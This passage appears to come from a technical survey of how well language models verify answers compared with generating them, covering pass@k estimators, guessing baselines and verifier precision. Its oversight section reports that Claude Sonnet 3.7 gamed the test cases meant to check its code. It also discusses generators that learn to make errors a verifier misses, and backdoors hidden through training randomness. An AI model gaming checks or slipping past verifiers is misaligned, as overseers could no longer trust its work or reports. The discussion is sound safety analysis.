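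The paper explains that Sudoku and 3SAT take exponential time to solve but polynomial time to check, whereas a matrix product "offers no such shortcut". It adds that checking an answer to the knowledge questions takes essentially the same knowledge as giving one, so a proposed answer doesn't help a model that has never learned the relevant fact about social science.

The second part is convincing within its limits, but the first is wrong about matrices. Computer scientists have known a quick check, Freivalds' algorithm, since the 1970s. To test whether $AB = C$, one picks a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. If $C$ is wrong, the two sides differ at least half the time, so ten rounds miss an error less than once in a thousand. Each round takes about $3n^2$ multiplications, while the ordinary method of computing the product takes $n^3$. For matrices with 100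 rows and columns, that is 30,000 per round against a million. For 3×3 matrices it is 27 either way, so the check saves nothing on matrices that small. A model that checks a product by recomputing it gets no benefit at any size. The low gain on this task may therefore be due to how the models check, and a model that used Freivalds' algorithm where it saves work might show a larger gain.

The paper cites larger gains and a higher ratio of verdict accuracy to answer accuracy as signs that the four tasks are easier to check. The gains are better evidence, because even a verifier that rejects everything has a high ratio on a hard task. AIME is also an outlier, possibly because some of the models had trained on similar problems.

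Most of the models in Song and colleagues' earlier study could not improve themselves on Sudoku, although the paper presents its results as extending their finding that models can. An average over many verifiers can show that checking usually helps on a task, but anyone planning to use a particular model still has to test that model.

### Models that produce what they cannot judge

Some researchers have argued that the gap is often reversed, with models better at generating output than at understanding it. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model's skill at producing text or images, unlike a person's, need not depend on a matching ability to understand them. Their experiments with language and images gave varied results but supported the idea overall. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how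 common the reversal is today.

Later studies with other aims have also found reversals. One example is the negative gains on Sudoku, where verification lowered accuracy because the verifier accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones. Song and colleagues also found that a reversal can depend on how the model is asked for its verdict. When they kept the top fifth of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model's GSM8K answers, ranked by the probability the model gave each of being "Correct", accuracy fell by 5.6 points. When the same model wrote out its reasoning before accepting or rejecting each answer, accuracy rose by 1.8 points. A finding that a model checks worse than it solves may therefore apply only to the verification method used.

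Davidson and colleagues produced a reversal in a different way. After a model had learned one of their invented facts, they changed the answer in all the training sentences and continued training. The model began to give the new answer and stopped giving the old one, but when asked to verify them it accepted both, probably because no training sentence labeled the old answer as wrong. A model that always gives the new answer and accepts both has an answer accuracy of 100% but a balanced verdict accuracy of 50% on that pair, a gap of −50 points. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a milder version of this verification problem with music charts. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the same chart position a week earlier or later than to reject a random song from the top ten.

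### From measured gaps to the oversight of AI

People who hope to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves often argue that checking is easier than doing, and that this also holds for judging whether an AI system is aligned, meaning that it acts as its users intend. If both premises are true, human oversight can keep up as the systems improve.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, state a careful version of the first premise. They assume that, for many of the tasks people care about, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. They propose training a reward model to predict users' judgements of outcomes, and training an agent to score well according to that model. Users could then train agents for tasks beyond their own abilities. For tasks too complex for users to judge unaided, agents trained this way would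 help them evaluate the next agent.

Leike and colleagues note an exception for questions with a yes-or-no answer, since a checker given only a "yes" has to work out the answer itself. They argue that checking is again easier than answering if the user also demands an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. The premise is hard to dispute when qualified by "for many tasks", but the Sudoku results suggest that a given checker may be unable to take advantage of a task being easier to check than to solve.

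Leike states the second premise explicitly, at least for alignment research, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He planned to have AI systems do most of that research while people evaluated it. As evidence, he says that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees can also agree because they share a blind spot. Leike grants that such examples do not prove the point for alignment research. He adds that if nobody could evaluate this research, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, which is a good reason to want the premise to be true but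 not evidence for it.

The premise may hold for only some of the research. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes empirical work, which resembles ordinary science, from kinds of work that may be unusually hard to evaluate. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic similarly distinguishes failures that have public benchmarks, such as deception, from problems that don't, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. Anthropic cites an argument by Bowkis and colleagues (2026) that, on problems without such benchmarks, flawed human judgement can miss an automated researcher's errors.

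A gap measured on GSM8K concerns a single answer with a known value, whereas calling a particular model aligned is a claim about how it will behave in every situation it may meet, including ones with opportunities that no test offered. No number of good actions can establish that claim, because a single bad one would refute it.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects an earlier step in the argument. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he traces most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to whether verification is generally easy. Wentworth expects that if he researched his own keyboard, refrigerator or flip-flops in depth, he would usually find a flaw that made his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't know to look for such flaws, so companies have no reason to remove them. He expects people who delegate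 alignment work to AI to miss flaws in the same way.

Leike uses consumer goods to support the opposite conclusion, arguing that comparing smartphones is far easier than building one. Both observations can be true, because a buyer may easily choose the better of two phones and still miss a serious fault in it. A commenter on Wentworth's post argues that a purchase only has to improve the buyer's life, even if a long investigation would have found something better. The disagreement is then partly about how much harm a missed flaw does. Shoppers can tolerate many missed flaws, but a flaw in the methods used to control a powerful AI system might be much harder to correct. Wentworth offers no count of flawed products, and his household example describes what he expects research would reveal, so it illustrates his view more than it supports it.

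Published measurements of the gap can do little to settle this dispute. Researchers need to know which answers are right, so they choose tasks with an answer key or a reliable rule. This excludes the cases where Wentworth expects checking to fail because nobody knows what to look for. The mistakes in these experiments are also accidental, made by generators attempting to solve the problem. A verifier that catches 90% of accidental mistakes offers no protection against a generator that has learned to make only the kinds it misses.

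Leike raises the same concern about deliberately misleading work. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model, and a reviewer who has never heard of this trick would not look for it. He suggests that rewriting a suspicious program from scratch may be easier than finding the hidden flaw if reviewers also cannot safely run the program.

Training can lead a model to make errors that its verifier misses, without any intention to mislead. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained a 7-billion-parameter model on its own answers, keeping only those that a 72-billion-parameter verifier accepted. They report that on some questions the smaller model settled on wrong answers that the verifier accepted. When they filtered with the true answers instead, the model's answers did not lose variety in this way. Leike's later essay *Alignment is not solved*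 (2026) notes that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early model trained heavily with reinforcement learning, was prone to gaming the test cases meant to check its code.

Supervisors can protect themselves by refusing work they cannot follow and asking for a simpler version, much as one can insist on a program that obviously halts. They can also have a second AI system look for flaws, since confirming a specific flaw is usually easier than establishing that there are none. Saunders and colleagues tested this second approach on summaries of short texts. People who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. When the summaries had been written by other people to mislead, readers with this help found the planted flaw 50% more often. This is one of the few relevant experiments in which the writers were trying to deceive, but they were human, and the texts were short enough for people to check without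 help. Larger models also showed no clear tendency to describe more of the flaws they could detect. A closer test of the oversight argument would train the generator to get past the verifier, then grade its answers with a key that neither had seen.

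## Scoring the generator on one attempt or many

Most versions of the gap compare the verifier's results with a score for the generator, and that score depends on how many attempts the generator gets. Pass@1 is the probability that a user who asks once gets a correct answer. Pass@k, which some papers call coverage, is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, so it also counts correct answers that the generator rarely produces.

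A model's score on one attempt can be far below its score on many. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested versions of Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 hand-written Python problems. The best version solved 37.7% of them in one attempt and 77.5% within 100 attempts. Scoring 77.5% while returning only one program per problem would require an oracle that picks a correct program whenever there is one. When Chen and colleagues instead returned the program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, the score was 44.5%, a selection gain of 6.8 points over one attempt and a shortfall of 33.0 points from the oracle.

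Pass@k is a realistic score when a reliable automatic check can replace the oracle. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software issues in one attempt and 56% within 250 attempts. The same unit tests identified the successful attempts and determined the score. A team could expect the higher figure if it already had tests of that quality, but not if it had only a bug report.

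### Estimating pass@k from a limited sample

The obvious method is to draw $k$ answers to each problem and note whether any is correct. This gives only a 0 or a 1 per problem, so the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct answers, and calculate what share of all possible sets of $k$ answers would include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

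They then average over problems. Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct and $k$ is 5. Of the 252 possible sets of five samples, 56 contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%. If fewer than $k$ samples are wrong, every set includes a correct one and the estimate is 100%.

Treating the observed success rate as the true one underestimates pass@5 on average. For the observed 20%, this shortcut gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67.2%. That is exactly right if the true success rate is also 20%, but at that rate, exactly two of the ten samples are correct only 30% of the time. Averaged over all the counts that could occur, the shortcut gives 59.4%, while the estimator of Chen and colleagues gives the true value of 67.2%.

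The formula assumes independent attempts, and the estimate is unstable unless $n$ is reasonably large compared with $k$. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises using the number of test cases for one program as $n$. This counts a program that passes eight of ten tests as eight successful attempts out of ten, when it is one failed attempt.

The best sampling temperature also depends on the number of attempts, $k$, because varied answers help only if there are enough attempts. For one Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Measuring both scores at one temperature therefore understates at least one of them.

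### How the number of attempts changes the gap

A generator that solves every problem with probability 0.3 on each attempt has a pass@1 of 30%, and so does one that always solves 30% of problems and never solves the rest. With 20 attempts, the first reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 30%.

No verifier can help the second generator, because its answers to any one problem are all right or all wrong. Its selection gain and shortfall are zero at every $k$. For the first generator, suppose a verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the system picks at random among the accepted answers, or among all of them if the verifier accepts none. The results, rounded to whole numbers, are:

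| Attempts | Pass@k | Accuracy of chosen answer | Selection gain | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 51% | 43% | 13 points | 8 points |
| 5 | 83% | 58% | 28 points | 25 points |
| 20 | 100% | 63% | 33 points | 37 points |

As in the babysitting example, the shortfall grows with the number of attempts even though the verifier stays the same. Comparing the verifier's shortfall on the two generators would also be misleading, because a shortfall of zero on the second doesn't measure the verifier's skill.

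The accuracy of the chosen answer levels off because extra attempts produce more right answers but also more wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that for this kind of selection the limit on a single problem is the share of accepted answers that are right, here 24 out of 38, or 63%. Pass@k has no such limit as long as the generator has some chance of success.

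Real generators fall between the two imaginary ones. Iyengar analysed the answers that Brown and colleagues had collected from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 128 competition problems from MATH. On average, the model solved a problem 27% of the time. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten tries. The measured success rates give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Average pass@1 is therefore not enough to predict pass@k.

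On the same problems, Brown and colleagues found that going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised pass@k from 82.9% to 98.4%. The best of their selection methods, which included majority voting and reward models, improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The gap between the two grew from 42 to 57 points, even though selection had not become worse.

Selection can also keep improving accuracy over more attempts. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) used a program to verify models' answers to questions about cause and effect. For the models trained on this task, accuracy with the verifier was still rising at 32 attempts, while accuracy with majority voting levelled off after 16. The experiment varied $k$ by taking the first $k$ answers from one fixed pool, so that differences between samples wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of $k$.

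How much a verifier could improve results on a benchmark depends on the model and the number of attempts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found a gap of 38.1 points between a Llama model's first answer and the best of 100. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) reports a gap of only 3.0 points for a newer Qwen model with five attempts. In 520 of its 594 pools, all five answers were the same letter. In 18 pools, a wrong first answer could have been replaced by a right one. One language-model selector did this in five of them, but it also replaced 15 right first answers with wrong ones. Because so few answers could be improved, even a low rate of rejecting right answers was enough to reduce accuracy.

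### How much of pass@k is guesswork

A generator that guesses at random among four options has a pass@1 of 25%, but its pass@10 is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94.4%. Choosing at random among its ten answers would still be right only 25% of the time, 69 points below pass@10. This shortfall reflects the number of options and attempts, not any hidden knowledge in the generator, and it would arise even if the options gave a verifier no clues.

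Questions without listed options can have the same problem. An earlier paper also titled *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. A Qwen2.5 model solved every problem at least once within 8,192 attempts, but guessing evenly among the 30 values would solve about 97% of the problems within 100 attempts.

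Brown and colleagues reported that Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems in one attempt but 57% within 10,000. This could mean that the model has abilities a good verifier would unlock. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, tested the less flattering explanation with a baseline that never reads the question. It lists the $k$ most frequent answers in the dataset's training portion and counts a problem as solved if the correct answer is on the list. They then measured how much of the remaining room for improvement a model filled:

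$$\frac{\text{pass@}k_{\text{model}} - \text{pass@}k_{\text{baseline}}}{1 - \text{pass@}k_{\text{baseline}}}$$

All eight Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, did worse than the baseline, so guessing could account for their apparent gains from repeated attempts. With 1,000 attempts, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 97%, against 73% for the baseline, closing 89% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. But ten of its answers followed by 990 guesses from the list scored 91%, so most of the benefit came from the first ten attempts. On a set of factual questions, where the baseline guessed among answers to the same type of question, it overtook the models once $k$ was large enough.

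The baseline is hard to beat because it never repeats a guess, whereas a generator often does, and it takes into account which answers are common in the dataset. Scoring below it does not prove that a model was guessing, so Yona and colleagues also read ten solutions in which Pythia-12B had reached the correct answer. Nine had faulty reasoning. In one of them, the model was finding how far a cyclist had ridden. It reached the equation 10 = 4x and concluded that x was 5, which happened to be the right distance.

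With better models, there is more reason to think that a rare correct answer comes from sound reasoning and not a guess. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked 25 GSM8K problems that a base model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of them, at least one solution had sound reasoning. They also argue that guessing is less of a concern for programs, because passing every unit test by luck is nearly impossible.

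*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping $k$ moderate, between 2 and 32. This range extends too high for multiple-choice questions, where blind guessing among four options already succeeds 94% of the time at $k = 10$. Reporting a guessing baseline at the same $k$ is safer than relying on a fixed range.

### Losing rare correct answers in training

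Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large $k$. This happened when Song and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on answers it had generated and accepted. They suggest that the model failed to recognise some of its rare correct answers, so that training moved it towards wrong ones. The gain from filtering also shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. They saw the same patterns on MATH.

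Yue and colleagues found a similar trade-off in reinforcement learning that used an answer key or unit tests, where a verifier's mistakes should matter much less. The trained models did better at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$.

Zhou (2026) offers an explanation in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*. The training method samples a small group of answers to each problem and updates the model based on the differences in their scores. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer and so provide almost no useful signal. Meanwhile, training on easier problems makes the model's answers less varied in general, so the rare correct solution can disappear before training reinforces it.

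Zhou's experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model partly support this account. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, training raised pass@1 from 10.2% to an average of 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. The drop is small, but it appeared in all three training runs. The evidence is clearer on problems that the base model solved about 0.2% to 10% of the time, where pass@256 fell by 39 points. There was no overall loss on the easier MATH500. Zhou avoided the loss on Omni-MATH by keeping the model close to its original behaviour on problems it had rarely solved, which raised pass@1 to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%.

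These results seem to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that a model kept giving varied answers when they used an answer key to filter its outputs for training. They trained the model only to imitate accepted answers, whereas reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely, which may explain the difference.

The change in pass@1 matters to the gap at least as much as the lost answers do. On Omni-MATH, the distance between pass@1 and pass@256 shrank from 58.9 points to 43.2 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Selection gain and shortfall add up to this distance, so their total fell by 15.7 points even though no verifier changed.

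Dragoi and colleagues doubt that the base models' lead at large $k$ shows broader ability, since some of it may come from luck. They propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction $\tau$ of its attempts. At a threshold of 20%, the two imaginary generators score 100% and 30%; at 50%, they score zero and 30%. Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of these scores over all thresholds:

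$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\;d\tau$$

Pass@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds, averaged over problems. It equals a weighted average, over thresholds from 0 to 100%, of the share of problems whose single-attempt success rate exceeds the threshold. All thresholds count equally at $k = 1$, but at $k = 20$ those below 10% carry 88% of the weight, so the score depends mostly on whether the model ever solves a problem.

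Before reinforcement learning, a Qwen2.5 model solved an average of 14.9% of problems at least a fifth of the time across five kinds of mathematics problem, but only 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. Cover@τ, the share of problems a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts, suits this comparison because it separates problems the model solves reliably from those it solves occasionally.

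### Success on every attempt

Someone who plans to let a model work unattended needs to know how likely it is to succeed on every attempt. The score pass^k is the probability that all $k$ attempts are correct. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the estimate is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. For example, if five of six samples are correct, the estimated pass@1 is 83%, pass@4 is 100% and pass^4 is 33%.

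*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) used both scores to test models on simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The 544 prompts form 136 families of four closely related versions, and the researchers sampled six answers to each prompt. From these, they estimated how a model would do with four attempts at each version, 16 in all. The top five models succeeded at least once in every family, but on average they got all 16 attempts right in 85.8% of families.

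A correct answer to one version of a question does not answer another, so the 100% is not an oracle score for any single question. Scores for individual prompts show how much a verifier could help. The table gives them for the best model, the weakest model and one in between.

| Model | Pass@1 | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
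| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

A perfect verifier choosing among four answers would add 0.1 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.0 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 14.9 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-6.2 Astra fails on few prompts, but it tends to fail on them every time, so sampling again rarely helps. If its errors were spread evenly over all prompts, it would get all 16 attempts right in only about 70% of families.

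The test probably makes the models look less reliable than they are on ordinary simple questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model in a trial group had failed on it. People answering the original version of each task were right 90.8% of the time. Still, small differences in pass@1 can matter a lot in repeated use. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single attempt and by 29.4 points when every attempt has to succeed.

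## Scoring the verifier by precision, recall and base rates

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers (its true positive rate, or recall) and 30% of wrong ones (its false positive rate). How far a user can trust an accepted answer depends on the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. Precision follows from these two rates and how often the generator is right.

### From acceptance rates to precision

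Of 1,000 answers from a generator that is right 20% of the time, 200 are right and 800 are wrong. The verifier accepts 180 of the right answers and 240 of the wrong ones, so its precision is 180 out of 420, or 42.9%. For a generator with accuracy $p$ and a verifier with true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$, the same steps give

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

The table applies this formula to the same verifier and three generators, assuming that all problems are equally hard.

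| Generator accuracy | Precision | Gain from filtering | Share of verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42.9% | 22.9 points | 74% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 25.0 points | 80% |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 points | 88% |

The weakest generator produces one right answer for every four wrong ones. Filtering multiplies that ratio by $t/f$, which is 3 for this verifier, so it leaves three right answers for every four wrong ones. A verifier that accepts 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has the same $t/f$ and therefore the same precision, but it keeps only a third as many answers.

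For a given $t/f$, the gain is largest when the generator's accuracy is $1/(1+\sqrt{t/f})$. For this verifier, the largest gain is 26.8 points, at an accuracy of 36.6%. Gains can therefore rise and then fall as generators improve, even if the verifier does equally well on all of them. The relative gain keeps rising, from 28.6% to 50% to 64.3%.

### What accuracy and balanced accuracy leave out

In the table, the verifier's accuracy rises from 74% to 88%, while the gain falls from 22.9 points to 6.4. With the strongest generator, a verifier that accepted every answer would be 90% accurate, two points better than this one, but would produce no gain. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found a similar divergence in real models. Larger verifiers were consistently more accurate and rejected fewer correct answers, but their false positive rates did not change consistently with size and often rose.

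Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. It doesn't depend on the generator's accuracy, so it is 80% in all three rows. But it treats the two kinds of error as equally important, so it can't distinguish between the four verifiers in the next table, which all have a balanced accuracy of 80%.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision, 20% generator | Precision, 50% generator | Precision, 90% generator |
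|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 38.5% | 71.4% | 95.7% |
| 90% | 30% | 42.9% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| 70% | 10% | 63.6% | 87.5% | 98.4% |
| 60% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A stricter verifier requires more attempts. With the 20% generator, the verifier in the second row accepts 42% of answers, so a system that keeps sampling until one is accepted needs 2.4 attempts on average. The strictest verifier accepts 12% and needs 8.3. A developer who can easily generate many answers would choose the strictest verifier. A teacher marking one answer per student might not, because it fails 40% of the students who were right. Readers need both acceptance rates, not just balanced accuracy, to work out which verifier suits them.

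### Resampling until the verifier accepts

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* defines verifier gain as the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy. This measure corresponds to rejection sampling, in which the generator keeps answering a problem until the verifier accepts an answer.

On each attempt, the system accepts a right answer with probability $pt$, accepts a wrong one with probability $(1-p)f$, and otherwise tries again. Let $a$ be the total probability of acceptance, $pt+(1-p)f$. The chance of eventually returning a right answer is

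$$pt\left[1+(1-a)+(1-a)^2+\dots\right]=\frac{pt}{a}$$

which is the precision. Verifier gain is therefore the improvement after unlimited attempts at a problem.

Real systems stop sooner. If a system allows $n$ attempts and returns the last one when the verifier has accepted none, the improvement is

$$\text{gain}\times\left[1-(1-a)^{n-1}\right]$$

because the final attempt goes to the user whatever the verdict. For the 90% and 30% verifier and the 20% generator, three attempts give 15.2 points and ten give 22.7, close to the limit of 22.9. The strictest verifier in the table has a limit of 80 points but reaches only 18.0 after three attempts and 54.7 after ten. Verifier gain can thus greatly overstate what a strict verifier adds within a realistic budget.

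The paper tested the measure by running the procedure on 12 models, the three smallest post-trained models from each of four families. It paired every model as generator with every model as verifier, giving 144 pairs. Each generator made up to ten attempts at a problem, and if the verifier rejected them all, the system kept the last. Averaged over the datasets, the measured improvement correlated with verifier gain, and the correlation was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three, as the formula predicts.

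This correlation supports using verifier gain to rank pairs of models. Computing verifier gain also takes much less compute than resampling because it needs only one round of verdicts. The correlation is weaker evidence for the size of the predicted improvement, since it would be the same if every prediction were twice the real improvement. Averaging over datasets can also hide a poor prediction on any one of them.

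### Pooled and per-problem precision

The size of the prediction may be wrong because the appendix of *When Does Verification Pay Off?* calculates precision from the generator's accuracy and the two acceptance rates over a whole dataset. Pooling the answers this way can show a gain where filtering achieves none, as in the earlier example with two questions. Resampling, by contrast, returns one answer per problem, so each problem counts equally.

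A second invented example, which comes from none of these papers, shows how good a useless verifier can look. Half the problems are easy, and the generator solves them 90% of the time. The other half are hard, and it solves them 10% of the time. The verifier accepts 90% of answers to easy problems and 10% of answers to hard ones, whether they are right or wrong. For 100 answers of each kind, the counts are:

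| Problems | Right answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 81 | 10 | 9 |
| Hard | 10 | 1 | 90 | 9 |
| All | 100 | 82 | 100 | 18 |

Overall, the verifier accepts 82% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones. Its pooled precision is 82%, 32 points above the generator's accuracy of 50%. Resampling until the verifier accepts an answer still leaves accuracy at 50%, because on each kind of problem the accepted answers are right exactly as often as unfiltered ones.

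Pooling can also understate the gain. Suppose the verifier instead accepts every answer to the easy problems and only the right answers to the hard ones. Among 200 answers it accepts 110, of which 100 are right, for a pooled precision of 90.9%. Resampling would return right answers to 90% of the easy problems and all of the hard ones, or 95% overall. The real gain is 45 points, while the pooled gain is 40.9. Verifier gain calculated over a dataset of mixed difficulty is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on what resampling can achieve, although the paper describes it as a bound.

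Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, avoid this by calculating precision separately for each problem. They sample 64 answers per problem, find the share of accepted answers that are correct, and average these shares over problems. The increase over the generator's accuracy is the gain from filtering that Song and colleagues defined, except that a problem contributes zero if the verifier rejects every answer to it. This measure would correctly give no gain in the invented example.

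The per-problem figure requires many answers to each problem, while the pooled figure requires only one. If only the pooled figure is practical, a paper could at least report it separately for easy and hard problems, which would reveal whether the verifier's scores only track problem difficulty.

### Hard problems and strong generators

The calculations so far treat the verifier's two acceptance rates as fixed. Zhou and colleagues measured how much they vary. They used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, each as both generator and verifier. They tested the models on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language. They defined a problem's difficulty by the generators' average success rate on it. The verifiers wrote out their reasoning before accepting or rejecting an answer.

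As problems got easier, verifiers accepted more of the right answers, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no consistent trend. Zhou and colleagues suggest that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare results, so on a hard problem they reject a right answer because their own is wrong. One of their examples is a probability puzzle about two bags of coloured balls, which the generators solved only 7.5% of the time. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o rejected the answer.

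This way of checking explains why balanced accuracy on the hard reasoning problems fell below the 50% expected from random verdicts. If a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it rejects every right answer, since none matches its own. It also accepts a wrong answer whenever the generator made the same mistake, which happens half the time if the mistakes are evenly spread. Balanced accuracy is then 25%, and precision is zero. With ten options, the verifier and generator would make the same mistake only one time in nine, and balanced accuracy would be 44%. On open-ended mathematics, where two models rarely make the same mistake by chance, it would approach 50%. A verifier can therefore score below chance when it can't solve the problem and there are few options.

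The generator's strength mainly affected how well the verifier detected errors. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics, it caught 68% of the errors made by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but only 17% of those made by Qwen3-32B, so its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. The rate of accepting right answers was mostly above 70% for all generators and rose only slightly with their strength. In the examples Zhou and colleagues examined, weak generators contradicted themselves, which the verifier could notice, while strong ones made a mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

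Strong and weak generators fail on different problems, so simply comparing how often a verifier catches their errors could not separate the difficulty of the problems from the subtlety of the errors. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared detection only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once. They drew one wrong answer per generator for each problem, repeated the draw eight times, and averaged the results.

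A rough calculation shows how such a change in the false positive rate affects the gain. Assume the verifier accepts 95% of right answers from both generators, and that the weaker generator is right 50% of the time and the stronger one 80%. Filtering then adds 24.8 points for the weaker generator and 2.1 for the stronger. If the stronger generator's errors were as easy to catch as the weaker one's, its gain would be 12.2 points. So a little over half of the decline comes from the stronger generator having fewer errors to remove, and the rest from its errors being harder to detect.

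Zhou and colleagues found that the gain from a GPT-4o verifier was largest for weak-to-medium generators. In their most striking example, which covers 181 mathematics problems that the models solved 70% to 80% of the time, filtering shrank the lead of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 over the 9-billion-parameter version from 10.3 points to 2.5. Over the full sets of problems, filtering closed more than 30% of the difference between most pairs of generators.

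Better problem-solvers were usually better verifiers, but how much better depended on the difficulty of the problems. On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's own ability. On hard ones, which the generators solved 10% to 30% of the time, it levelled off at around 65%. When the generator was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 both added little as verifiers, so GPT-4o had little advantage. Zhou and colleagues conclude that larger verifiers alone cannot overcome this, but a comparison of two outdated models can't establish such a limit. Two Qwen3 models with long written reasoning caught more errors on easier problems than on harder ones, which the ordinary models had not done consistently, but they too caught fewer errors from stronger generators.

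### What balancing the sample changes

Zhou and colleagues measured the acceptance rates by giving each verifier eight of a generator's 64 answers to a problem, four right and four wrong when there were enough of each. If only one of the 64 answers was right, they used it and seven wrong ones.

Balancing makes the rates more reliable when either right or wrong answers are scarce. It should not shift the rates on any single problem, since the true positive rate is computed only from right answers and the false positive rate only from wrong ones. But it changes the average over problems, because a hard problem now contributes as many right answers as an easy one. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right answers to a problem that the generator solves 90% of the time, and 60% of right answers to one it solves 10% of the time. The true positive rate is 91.5% over all the generator's right answers,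 but 77.5% in a balanced sample. The balanced figure better reflects how the verifier performs across varied problems, while the unbalanced one describes how it performs on the answers the generator actually produces.

Balancing affects precision more directly, because it fixes the base rate at 50%. The verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones has a precision of 75% on a balanced sample, but only 42.9% when the generator is right 20% of the time. To predict performance in use, an experimenter has to use the generator's real accuracy in the formula, ideally problem by problem. For the gains they report, Zhou and colleagues define precision over all 64 answers, which preserves the natural mix of correct and incorrect ones.

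### Choosing the cut-off

A verifier that gives scores accepts different shares of right and wrong answers at each cut-off. Raising the cut-off lowers both shares, and precision improves only if the share of wrong answers accepted falls proportionally more. For example, a verifier might accept 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones at a cut-off of 0.5, 60% and 10% at 0.8, and 20% and 5% at 0.95. If the generator is right half the time, precision is 75%, then 85.7%, then 80%. Precision falls at the strictest cut-off because a few wrong answers have very high scores, so moving from 0.8 to 0.95 removes a larger share of the accepted right answers than of the accepted wrong ones.

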